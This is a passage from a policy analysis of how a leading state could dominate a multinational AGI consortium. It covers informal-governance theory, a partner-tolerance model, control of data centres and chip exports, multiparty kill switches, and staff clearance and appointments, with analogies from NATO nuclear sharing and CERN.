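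Stone's prediction looks the safer starting point for AGI. He expects more informality where power is more lopsided and where the leading state's interests can change suddenly, and he observes that the European Union runs security policy more informally than trade. A joint AGI project would have a very strong member whose stakes could jump overnight, for example after a rival's breakthrough. Theories of the liberal order are little help here, since Glaser (2019) criticises them for focusing on relations among members and neglecting relations with outsiders.

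Ikenberry's reasoning is also less reassuring when applied to AGI. In a passage Henry Nau quotes in the 2002 exchange, Ikenberry explains that the victor has reason to bind itself because it starts out "sitting on a declining power base" and wants to preserve its advantages. A government close to building AGI might expect its power to grow enormously, and would then have little reason to settle the terms early. It might still accept limits at the project's founding, when it needs partners' chips or money, so partners would be wise to secure what they want before the project succeeds.

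### Five questions for each clause

The following procedure is original to this reference and draws on both theories. For each clause of the charter, the analyst notes who has the formal right to decide, then works out who could decide in practice. The second answer has to come from maps, contracts, staff lists and national laws, because it is rarely stated in the clause.

1. **Who has custody?** A state that physically holds something can use it, move it or switch it off without asking. Partners who own a share of it need that state's cooperation to enforce their rights. The analyst should ask where the thing is, whose police can enter the building and whose citizens operate it.

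2. **Who can act before a board could meet?** This is a comparison of two times: how long the leading state needs to carry out the act, and how long the board needs to hear of it, assemble and vote. If the leading state needs an hour and the board two days, the board can only react. The IMF's directors met after others had already settled the size of the Mexican loan.

3. **Who alone has the information?** Partners cannot object to something that they do not know about. They may also learn of it too late, or have no way to check what they have been told. A clause that gives every member a right to reports is worth little if one member's officials write them all.

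4. **Can the act pass as routine or as security?** A routine act never reaches a vote. A security act may reach one, but partners may have to take the reasons on trust. The body that decides makes a difference here. Stone finds informal influence cheapest where an organisation's executives have wide discretion, and hardest where judges must justify a ruling in legal terms. Open debate among governments falls in between, because someone can still fix the agenda beforehand.

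5. **What would it cost the leading state in its partners' trust?** The cost depends on whether partners would notice, how much they would mind and what they could do about it afterwards. A state that no longer needs its partners pays nothing.

Custody and speed matter most. A state that has both can complete the act whatever the voting rule, and its partners can only respond afterwards. A state that has only better information or a convenient label for the act can delay objections, but it cannot stop its partners from blocking the act once they understand what is happening.

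Suppose a charter lets members admit a new state by a two-thirds vote. The leading state can lobby, but the vote will probably settle the question, because nobody has custody of anything the decision depends on, there is no hurry, and every member knows who has applied. Now suppose another clause lets the project's director spend up to a fixed sum between board meetings. The director can act within a day and describe each payment as routine, and no single payment is worth disputing. A government on good terms with the director could influence a lot of spending this way, even if the board can review the accounts once a year.

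The theories agree on clauses like these. They disagree on clauses under which the leading state could act alone but would damage its partners' trust by doing so. Ikenberry would expect restraint, and Stone would expect restraint until a crisis. An analyst should write down both forecasts for such a clause and the kind of crisis in which they would differ, and give Stone's more weight if the leading state's government places little value on the organisation.

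### How many overrides a partner will tolerate

A rough calculation can put a number on the question about trust, starting from Stone's condition that membership must stay worth more to a partner than leaving. The example and its numbers were invented for this reference.

Let B be the benefit that a partner gets from the consortium in a normal year, p the chance in any year that the leading state overrides the rules, L the partner's loss from one override, and O the yearly value of its outside option. The partner stays as long as

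B − pL ≥ O

Rearranged, this gives the highest chance of an override that the partner will accept:

p ≤ (B − O) / L

With B = 10, O = 6 and L = 20, the limit is 4/20, or 0.2, so the partner tolerates at most one override every five years on average. At that rate its expected yearly benefit is 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, the same as it could get elsewhere.

Partners with worse alternatives tolerate more overrides. If O falls to 2, the limit rises to 0.4, or two overrides in five years. If O rises to 9, the limit falls to 0.05, or one in twenty years. A leading state that wants to override its partners often will therefore prefer dependent ones. A partner that wants to be treated well should maintain its own laboratories and chip supply, much as governments that disliked the IMF built up reserves.

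Nobody can observe p directly, so partners have to estimate it from the leading state's behaviour. Suppose a partner's first estimate is 0.1. Its expected benefit is then 8, which is above 6. If an override leads it to raise the estimate to 0.25, the expected benefit falls to 5 and the partner leaves. An override loses trust by raising this estimate, but partners can also raise their estimates before a consortium exists. If allies drew the conclusion Ikenberry describes from the events of 2025 and 2026, they would start with a higher estimate than they would have a decade earlier, and one breach might be enough to make them leave.

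The formula counts every override as a loss for the partner, although some partners may welcome a particular one. It also omits what a partner would lose by leaving and the possibility that several partners would leave together, which would hurt the leading state far more than a single departure.

Verdier reaches a related result in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, using a formal model of security arrangements based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by cheating although all would do better if nobody did. He finds that informal arrangements can last when outside options exist, but only in the milder versions of the dilemma. An override that settled who controls AGI would probably not be a mild case.

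### When one override can be permanent

In the example, the loss of 20 equals two years of normal benefits, after which cooperation resumes. The chance of an override that the partner will tolerate falls quickly if it loses its benefits for longer. In the table, B stays at 10 and O at 6, and an override makes the partner lose its whole benefit for the stated time.

| Time the partner goes without benefits | Loss L | Highest yearly chance it accepts |
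|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 | 20 percent (one in 5 years) |
| 5 years | 50 | 8 percent (one in 12 or 13 years) |
| 10 years | 100 | 4 percent (one in 25 years) |
| 30 years | 300 | 1.3 percent (one in 75 years) |

No partner could tell from experience which of these risks it was running. Even if the chance of an override were 20 percent a year, three years would pass without one about half the time. A short record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence, and a partner that waited for bad behaviour before reacting could react too late.

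The table also assumes that the partner could still get 6 a year by leaving. If AGI gave the leading state power over outsiders as well, leaving would lose its value too. With O at zero, the partner in the last row would accept a yearly chance of 3.3 percent instead of 1.3, because it would have nowhere better to go. Its continued membership would therefore not show that it was content.

The leading state's calculation changes even more. Suppose it gains 5 a year from its partners' cooperation and looks ten years ahead, so the cooperation is worth 50. Overriding its partners would bring a single gain of 30. If they would certainly leave in response, it refrains, because it would lose more than it gained. If there is only an even chance that they would leave, the expected loss is 25, so it overrides them.

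Now suppose that the override would put the leading state so far ahead that it no longer needed its partners' money, chips or consent. Their trust and future cooperation would then be worth nothing to it, so the fear of losing them would no longer restrain it. Any gain, however small, would be enough reason for it to use the override.

Both theories fail if an override is permanent. In Stone's theory, the leading state gets its way when its interests are intense, and in exchange the other states get more than their share of control in normal years. After a permanent override, there would be no normal years in which to repay them. In Ikenberry's theory, the losers accept defeat because it is temporary, which would not be true of a permanent override.

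It is uncertain whether AGI could make an override permanent. A model that one state had seized would become outdated, and partners who still controlled chips or chipmaking equipment could build newer models or withhold supplies. But a sufficiently capable AI might help its owner replace those suppliers. The leading state's leaders might also override their partners in the mistaken belief that their control would last. In his 2019 preface, Ikenberry recalls that some Bush administration officials believed American dominance could sustain itself, and he observes that anyone who believed this would see much less value in partnership and legitimacy. The administration invaded Iraq before it had to reckon with the consequences.

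Other restraints would remain, including Congress, the courts and the consciences of the officials who would have to carry out the order. Forethought also hopes that few democratic leaders want to become autocrats, which would be another restraint. These restraints could well be enough, but a charter does not create them and partners cannot enforce them.

When considering trust, the analyst should therefore check whether partners could undo the act afterwards. If they could not, the analyst should give the loss of trust no weight and base the forecast on custody and speed. Partners would need safeguards that work before the act, such as equipment that one state cannot run alone, because these would work even against a government that no longer cared about its reputation.

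## Custody of compute: who can run, stop or starve the data centres

Only physical safeguards work against a government that does not care about its reputation, and a joint AGI project's largest physical assets would be its data centres. A data centre needs land, electricity, skilled staff, working chips and legal permission to run. Losing any one of these stops it, so several governments may be able to stop a site that only one of them could run. A government can also starve a site by leaving it open but denying it new chips and spare parts, though this is much slower.

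### Where the compute stands and who owns it

The largest known AI data centres are all in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that studies them using satellite images and building permits, estimates their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their peak speed.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
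| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 megawatts | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 megawatts | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 megawatts | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 megawatts | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 megawatts | 769,000 |

Together they have about 4.4 gigawatts of capacity, not far short of the five that Belfield thought a single training run might need by 2030. The list could be missing a large site elsewhere, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at about 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

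The best breakdown by country is older. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. That left roughly a tenth for everyone else, including all eight partners in Forethought's founding group.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A consortium that hired one of these developers might therefore train its models on machines that neither of them owned.

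The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend some 670 billion dollars on computing clusters this year, out of almost a trillion worldwide, but it calls the American lead fragile because of domestic limits such as grid capacity. Belfield names Canada, France and Scandinavia as places with cheap industrial energy and plenty of generating capacity. Those countries could use their energy supply to bargain with the United States.

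### Four holds on one site

The host state and the local power company can cut a data centre's electricity, and the host's police can block access to the site. This is the easiest form of control to see, but it only lets them stop a site, not run it.

The company that operates a data centre has the passwords. Its engineers decide which jobs the machines run, and they can copy what is stored there. A government that can command the company can therefore use the data centre without sending anyone to the site.

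A chipmaker keeps some control over its chips after selling them. Nvidia's chips accept only firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) that Nvidia has digitally signed. The chipmaker also supplies replacements, which matter because hardware fails often in large data centres. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced most of them to hardware.

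The host state's law covers everyone on the site. Its courts can issue warrants and its ministers can give orders to the company, the utility and the staff.

| Hold | Site in Texas | Dutch site, American operator | Dutch site, Dutch operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | United States | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| Operating company | United States | United States, through the parent company | Netherlands |
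| Firmware and parts | United States | United States | United States |
| Law | United States | Dutch law on site; American law binds the parent and the chips | Dutch law on site; American law binds the chips |

No partner state could run, stop or starve a data centre in Texas. Moving the site to the Netherlands would let the Dutch government stop it, but the government would have a chance of running it alone only with a Dutch operator. Even then, the site would depend on an American chip supplier, because the main alternatives to Nvidia, such as Google's and Amazon's own chips, are also American.

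### What immunity would protect

A consortium could ask its host for a headquarters agreement, a treaty that gives an international organisation a protected legal position. The best-known example is the 1947 agreement between the United Nations and the United States. American law generally applies inside the UN's New York headquarters, but American officials need the Secretary-General's consent to enter on official duty. The United States also promised that if electricity or water ran short, it would give the UN's needs the same importance as those of essential American agencies. A 1946 convention exempts UN property from search, requisition and confiscation, and from import and export restrictions on articles for official use.

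On paper, similar terms would prevent most of what partners fear. Police could not enter, even with a warrant, and the government could not lawfully seize the machines or use export law to stop the consortium moving its own equipment abroad. Three gaps would remain.

Immunity belongs to the organisation, but a consortium on Forethought's plan would hire companies to do the work, and the American government could serve its order on them instead. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American statute, providers subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad, so a warrant served in the United States could reach data at an allied site. Immunity can cover an organisation's property when others hold it, but if the consortium rented its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the chips would not be its property.

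Domestic law may also give a consortium less protection than a treaty would. Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the president decides which organisations qualify for privileges and can later limit or withdraw them. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Act gives organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which generally does not cover lawsuits over their commercial activity in the United States. A consortium that sold access to its models would be engaged in commercial activity, so it would need broader immunity in its own treaty.

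An agreement with the host state may also be hard to enforce. In 1987 Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN. The International Court of Justice advised that the United States had to submit the dispute to arbitration, but Washington refused. A federal judge in New York saved the mission in 1988, ruling that Congress had not clearly meant to override the UN headquarters agreement. The government did not appeal, so the agreement held. But Congress could still have overridden it with plainer words, since American courts apply a clear later statute over an earlier treaty. The case also took months, and a seized data centre could do a good deal of work before a court ruled.

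Immunity is most useful against routine interference, such as a prosecutor's search or a creditor's claim. It also makes a seizure a clear breach, so a state that seized a data centre would lose more of its partners' trust. Immunity does not give the consortium its own guards at the site.

### American bombs on allied soil

Under NATO nuclear sharing, the United States has kept custody of nuclear weapons on its allies' territory for more than sixty years. It keeps B61 nuclear bombs in Europe for use by its own aircraft and those of some allies. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated that there are about 100 bombs at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, down from a peak of some 7,300 American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1971.

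The allies own the land at these bases, and most also provide aircraft and trained pilots, but Americans keep custody of the bombs. At each of the four bases where allied squadrons have the nuclear role, a US Air Force unit of well over a hundred people guards and maintains the bombs, which are stored in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters. Each bomb has a permissive action link, an internal coded lock that disables the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

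American law required American custody of nuclear weapons. In 1960 members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases and found armed aircraft, with allied pilots on alert, guarded by a single American sentry with a rifle. The committee found that one soldier could not enforce custody but a lock could, so in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO.

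Allies that host American nuclear weapons can take part in NATO's nuclear planning, refuse to fly the mission, and send the weapons home. France ordered allied forces off its soil in 1966, and they had left by the following spring. But allies cannot use a bomb without the American president's authorisation and the codes.

After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkish authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base, which then held an estimated 50 American nuclear bombs, and arrested its Turkish commander. The base ran on generators for about a week. The cut disrupted American operations there but gave Turkey, the host state, no control over the bombs.

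An allied data centre with an American operator would be in much the same position as the Incirlik air base in Turkey, except that the host could stop it far more effectively. Bombs in a vault need almost no electricity, but a gigawatt data centre needs the continuous output of a power station, and backup generators are unlikely to keep it training through a long power cut. However, the operator could send the data centre's most valuable contents out over a cable, whereas bombs have to be flown out.

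At the American sites, the United States would be both host and custodian, as it is for the warheads in its own silos, where no ally controls a lock.

### Washington's hold over chips abroad

The United States controls chips abroad mainly through export licences. According to GAO, the Commerce Department can require licences to export, re-export or transfer controlled items, and it alone is responsible for enforcing the rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, this power extends to chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia.

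In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it was meant partly to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Eighteen allies, including every partner in Forethought's founding group, could buy chips with few restrictions. American cloud companies that wanted the broadest permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, the same share Forethought would place there.

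In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". It formally remained in place until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule then removed most of it, including the control on exporting model weights, but kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips.

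The new rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying recipients whose headquarters or parent company is American. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested Singapore as neutral ground for MAGIC. A consortium that set up there today would need American permission to buy its chips, while an American company in Singapore might not.

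The controls also apply after a chip is sold. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for covered chips if it will provide more computing than roughly 760 H100 chips, a very small number by current standards, to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies even if the owner changes the chips' use later, and even if that owner had no part in the original export. If China joined Forethought's consortium after the founding, as Forethought hopes, Washington could use this rule to keep Chinese companies off allied machines however the members voted.

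BIS (2026) released the rule, written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, on 15 November. It took effect on 19 November, before the public comment period began. A notice to a single company can be even faster. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that its H20 chip now needed a licence for China, and within a week Nvidia announced a charge of up to 5.5 billion dollars. In January 2026, before the November rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications. American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times in under two years, each time by executive action, so a partner planning a data centre that will take three years to build has little reason to rely on the current policy.

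Technology for checking chips' locations is arriving more slowly. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States, except the largest, to use Fleet Intelligence, software that reports a chip's identity and location for BIS audits. It covers over 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin. The software relies on operating data and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the computer that contacted it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing the research centre CSET, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip has left the Netherlands,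 but not which building it is in.

Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require checks through inspections, company statements or location signals. In mid-November it was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association says such mandates may be infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

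In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers would exploit them. The location bill would not mandate either, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Nvidia repeated the denial when it introduced its location software that December, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*. If Nvidia is right, Washington cannot remotely switch off an allied data centre through its chips, but it could cut off future supplies or order an American operator to shut the centre down.

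Cutting off a site's supply of new chips would work mostly by making the site obsolete. If 10 percent of its chips failed every year and were not replaced, it would still have 81 percent of its capacity after two years. Epoch has found that the power capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that trend continued, that capacity would double more than twice in the same two years, so the starved site would keep working but fall too far behind to compete.

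### Spreading the sites

Forethought and Bostrom both want data centres in several countries. As the Dutch example showed, this lets each host stop its own site. It would also prevent Washington from seizing every site at once. However, the scale of the data centres makes it difficult to spread them across countries.

If the world's compute is counted as 100 units, the May 2025 shares put roughly 75 in the United States, 15 in China and 10 everywhere else. A consortium with 20 units, half of them in partner countries, would need as much compute in those countries as existed in total outside the United States and China. The partners would have to build new sites with chips that need American approval. If the US government then seized the ten units in the United States, it could combine them with private American compute, while the partners would have only the other ten.

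Spreading the data centres across partner countries protects the partners only if they also replace the American operator, whose engineers would take orders from its head office. A Dutch company with Dutch engineers could keep its site running after a break with Washington, at least until the chips aged.

### Kill switches that every member holds

Forethought proposes kill switches for the American sites, available to the leaders of all the founding members. How much protection the switches provide depends on how they work.

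The simplest off switch trips the circuit breakers or cuts the network connection. It stops the machines in seconds, but whoever controls the building can have an electrician undo it. A shutdown command sent to the chips is harder to undo, but the host can easily block it by disconnecting the outside line first.

An expiring licence is the better design. Each chip runs only while it holds a valid, digitally signed permit, and shuts down if no new one arrives, so a state that cuts the line loses the use of the chips. Belfield describes a related idea, multiparty control, in which the chips for a training run start only after every party has cryptographically approved the job. He compares this to distributing a veto. Such features would require new generations of chips, so they would give little control over the millions already installed.

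Even if the chips need renewable permits to run, two weaknesses remain. If a permit lasts 30 days, a government that seizes the site the day after a renewal has 29 days of use, enough to run a finished model and move it elsewhere. And if Nvidia alone signs the firmware, Washington could order it to issue a version that ignores permits. Partners would need a share in the firmware signing key as well, or a chip that refuses updates without their consent.

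The members must also settle how many of them it takes to stop the machines. Suppose any one of nine founders can do it, and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake, because it was hacked, or as blackmail. The chance of at least one stoppage in a year is then 1 − 0.98⁹, or nearly 17 percent. Now suppose instead that the machines run on permits that renew only when six of the nine agree. No single partner can cause a stoppage, any four together can, and the United States needs five partners to keep running. That seems a fair balance, although the United States would have to let four small allies switch off a machine in Texas. Permissive action links, the code locks on American nuclear weapons, were easier to introduce because the state that ordered the locks also kept the codes.

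### The states that make the machines, memory and chips

Some partners control parts of the supply chain that the United States cannot quickly replace. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Belfield notes that many steps in the chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

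Forethought lists what these states could threaten: withholding chips and lithography machines, supplying China instead, or banning their citizens from working on American projects.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. This suggests that a cut-off can keep even a big state with a determined industrial policy far behind for years. Huawei is an imperfect guide to how the partners would fare, because it also has to do without the best chipmaking tools.

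It would be much harder to cut off the United States' chip supply. It has its own memory maker, Micron, and TSMC now produces advanced chips in Arizona. ASML's light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego, so a Dutch embargo would probably prompt the United States to withhold them. TSMC is the most important supplier, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group. South Korea and Japan would also risk losing American protection if they withheld supplies.

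The larger problem is that a lithography embargo acts slowly. It affects chips that factories would have made a year or more later, while chips already in a data centre keep running. Refusing to service installed lithography machines would hurt sooner, but still only after weeks or months. Supplier states therefore have the most leverage while the consortium is negotiating its charter or waiting for its next generation of chips, and little on the day of a seizure. They should use that leverage early to obtain things like expiring permits and a partner-run site, and avoid delivering everything in advance.

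### The forecast for compute

Washington would have custody of the data centres on American soil. It could act within hours, while the consortium's board would need days, and it could call the action a security measure. In ordinary years it would have little reason to interfere with how the consortium schedules its machines. It would instead exert influence through the timing of chip deliveries to allied sites and the conditions attached to export licences, which officials could present as routine. In a crisis, such as a rival's breakthrough or a suspected theft, it would take control of the American sites before consulting its partners and tell American operators abroad to stop work. Partners could shut down their own sites but probably could not keep them running for long.

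Stone's forecast deserves more weight here than Ikenberry's theory, which suggests that a headquarters agreement and years of cooperation would hold Washington back. The host has custody of the data centres and can act faster than its partners, and the agreement offers a remedy only after the host has acted. Frequent seizures are unlikely, though, because even a government that cared little for its partners would rather keep their money and engineers than run half a project alone, at least until AGI made them unnecessary.

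Some evidence for or against the forecast would appear before the consortium trained anything. The forecast gains support if American companies operate the allied sites, those sites need a separate export licence for each shipment, and Nvidia keeps sole control of the firmware key. It loses support if Congress writes a standing licence for the consortium into law, the partners' engineers run an allied site for a month without American help, or the members test the expiring permits by letting them lapse at a site in the United States.

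Later disputes would provide evidence of who holds control. If an allied site waited for chips while American sites received theirs, and the delay ended after the allied government changed its vote, that would suggest the United States was quietly using chip supplies as leverage. The strongest evidence against the forecast of American control would be if an American president wanted a training run in Texas to continue, lost the vote, and let the machines stop.

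## Clearance of staff and appointment to key posts

If other members outvoted the leading state to stop a training run in Texas, the engineers on duty would still have to carry out the decision. A state that chooses those engineers and their managers can influence much of what the project does without winning a vote.

### Why a joint project would vet its staff

A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see secret information up to a certain level. An ordinary employer checks criminal records and past jobs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) explains that clearance investigators also look into a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. They may use a polygraph, and lying to them can have legal consequences. They are looking for people whom a foreign intelligence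 service could bribe, blackmail or recruit. Only a government has the intelligence files and legal powers to do this thoroughly.

One disloyal employee could steal the project's main product by copying the model weights. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Koreans who got American IT jobs with stolen identities. They also estimate that protection against the most capable states would take at least five years and the active help of national security agencies. A consortium that wanted such protection would have to rely on some member's agencies.

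Proposals for a joint project call for vetting, but most don't specify who would do it. Hausenloy and colleagues want scientists at MAGIC to work under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", with prison for those who leak. Miotti, one of the same authors, explicitly calls for clearances in *Taking control* (2025). But an international body has no police files or prisons, so a member state would have to provide both. Belfield is the clearest about who would do the vetting, which he leaves to American agencies. In *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the European think tank CFG, a partner's access to less sensitive research depends on its trust level and clearance, while work with military uses stays with in-house teams that collaborate very little with outsiders. The laboratory's leadership decides which programmes belong in which tier, so choosing the leaders is also a security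 decision.

Forethought's draft treaty contains no clause on vetting or appointments. Neither is on its list of major decisions, so the United States could settle both alone with its 52 percent of the votes. The draft requires that the AI not be loyal to any single country, but it has no similar requirement for staff.

### How a refusal works

Among allies, each government usually clears its own nationals. Even the highest clearance does not entitle anyone to see a particular secret. The state that owns the information decides what to release to each ally, and security officers then divide it into compartments, each open only to the people on a named list.

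Compartments are sensible protection. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that building a large model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. It recommends limiting access to those who need it, for only as long as they need it. But compartments become a problem for partners when one state staffs a whole compartment.

| Team | What it sees or controls | What partners lose if one state staffs it alone |
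|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model files and the machines that hold them | Early warning that someone has copied the model |
| Evaluation | Tests for dangerous abilities | Their own view of what the model can do |
| Security monitoring | Logs of who opened which file | Evidence of misuse |
| Cluster operations | The jobs running on the chips | Knowledge of undeclared training runs |

Only the few people on every access list would know what the whole project was doing. If they all came from the leading state, board members from other states would have to rely on their account of it.

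Clearance and appointment decisions can reduce partner states' share of key posts without an announced policy, even if officials could defend each refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 Americans and 400 people from partner states apply to work on the project, and that American officials control access. They clear 90 percent of the Americans and half of the others, which leaves 540 and 200. They then choose people for the team with access to the model weights at the same rates, which leaves 486 and 100. Partners made up 40 percent of the applicants, but they make up 27 percent of the cleared staff and 17 percent of the weights team.

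American law gives partners' nationals little protection if they are refused access. Under a 1995 executive order, an American who is refused a clearance normally gets a written explanation and a chance to appeal, although the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance. Foreign nationals can generally get only limited access for a specific project, and only to information that the United States would release to their country. They cannot appeal a decision not to release it. A president can also withdraw access from political opponents, as Donald Trump did in March 2025 to a list of people that included Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton.

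Companies need clearances too, and the American rules treat foreign ownership as a risk. The usual remedy is to put cleared American citizens between the foreign owner and the secrets. BAE Systems, a British company, owns a large American defence business on these terms, and its British directors cannot see some of that business's work. Partner governments that bought nearly half of an AGI project could likewise be barred from seeing some of its work.

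### What NATO allies may know about American bombs

The United States has shared information about its nuclear weapons with NATO allies since 1965 under the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (reproduced on Likumi.lv, Latvia's legal database). Each government investigates and clears its own nationals, but nobody gets access "solely by virtue of rank, appointment, or security clearance". The United States decides which information allies need. Article VI also lets it specify which categories of people may see the information and add any other restriction it thinks necessary, whatever the rest of the treaty provides.

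The United States keeps some control over documents after allies receive them. Allies need American approval to copy a Secret document, except in an emergency, and only the United States can lower its classification. An ally that uses the information to make an invention must make that invention available to the United States for defence purposes without charge. The security annex, which the Dutch government published in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag* (2020), also requires a yearly report to the United States on every document, its distribution and any losses. American security teams may visit allied agencies to check how they protect the material. The annex does not give allies a matching right to check how Americans handle American secrets.

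Joining the treaty does not guarantee access either. Croatia became a party in January 2011, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Text of Agreement between Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (2013) shows that President Obama approved sharing atomic information with Croatia only in September 2013, and that the agreement then had to sit before Congress for 60 days of continuous session.

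This arrangement has lasted, and states still want to join it, as Finland did in June 2024. Allies evidently prefer partial knowledge to none, and Ikenberry could fairly count the treaty as a success. But the text lets the United States decide what to share, so the treaty restrains it very little. Although the treaty can end only by unanimous agreement, Washington could stop sending information at any time without breaking it. Partners in an AGI consortium should read the security annex as closely as the voting rules, because an article like Article VI would matter more than most of those rules.

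### Export rules inside the firm

The United States can also restrict foreign staff through export law. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) define a "deemed export" as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. According to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, the employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same item to the worker's home country, and the rule does not apply to permanent residents. An employer may therefore need a licence for a Chinese engineer but not for a Dutch engineer doing the same work.

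US export rules for commercial goods and for arms treat people with more than one nationality differently. The commercial rules count only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat an Indian who becomes British as British. The arms rules count every citizenship a person holds or has held, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. An engineer who was born Iranian and became Dutch would be Dutch under the commercial rules and both Iranian and Dutch under the arms rules. If Washington moved some AI work onto the arms list, she could lose access to it without the consortium deciding anything about her.

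Now that BIS no longer controls exports of model weights, the deemed export rule would matter most for staff who work with controlled chip technology. BIS could extend the rule to weights by controlling their export again.

The host state also issues visas. The UN headquarters agreement obliges the United States to let delegates reach the UN, but in 2025 the US government refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and his delegation. An AGI consortium's engineers would probably have weaker protection than a head of state.

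### CERN, where research is open

CERN works without this system of clearances. Its 1953 convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, so it has little secret information to protect. Scientists from across Europe come for a time and then return to their own institutions, an arrangement that Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* praises for spreading knowledge among the member states. Hausenloy and colleagues mention, without giving a source, that CERN scientists who handle classified information need a clearance, but if so, these scientists are exceptions.

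When CERN's members wanted to exclude people, they had to do it openly. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the governing council, in which every member state has a vote, decided to end cooperation with Russia. The decision took effect in November 2024, a date everyone knew well in advance. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access, though Russian scientists who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay.

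An AGI project could follow CERN's example only for research it was willing to publish. Physicists can share their data without helping anyone build a rival collider, but anyone who copied an AGI project's weights would have the model. CFG's two tiers are a reasonable compromise, provided the leading state cannot move a programme into the closed tier whenever partners ask awkward questions.

### Reserved posts and double posts

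Appointments, like clearances, determine who will have information and who will act first. NATO's top military commander in Europe has always been an American, starting with Dwight Eisenhower in 1951. The US president nominates the officer and the allies approve. The officer also commands American forces in Europe and, in that role, takes orders from Washington.

Holding both posts lets the United States act through NATO when the allies agree. When they hesitate, the same commander can use American forces under American orders, with a full view of allied plans. General Wesley Clark held both posts during NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo. American planners kept stealth aircraft and cruise missile missions on a separate list closed to the allies, and the French defence ministry later complained that Washington had run part of the war outside NATO's procedures.

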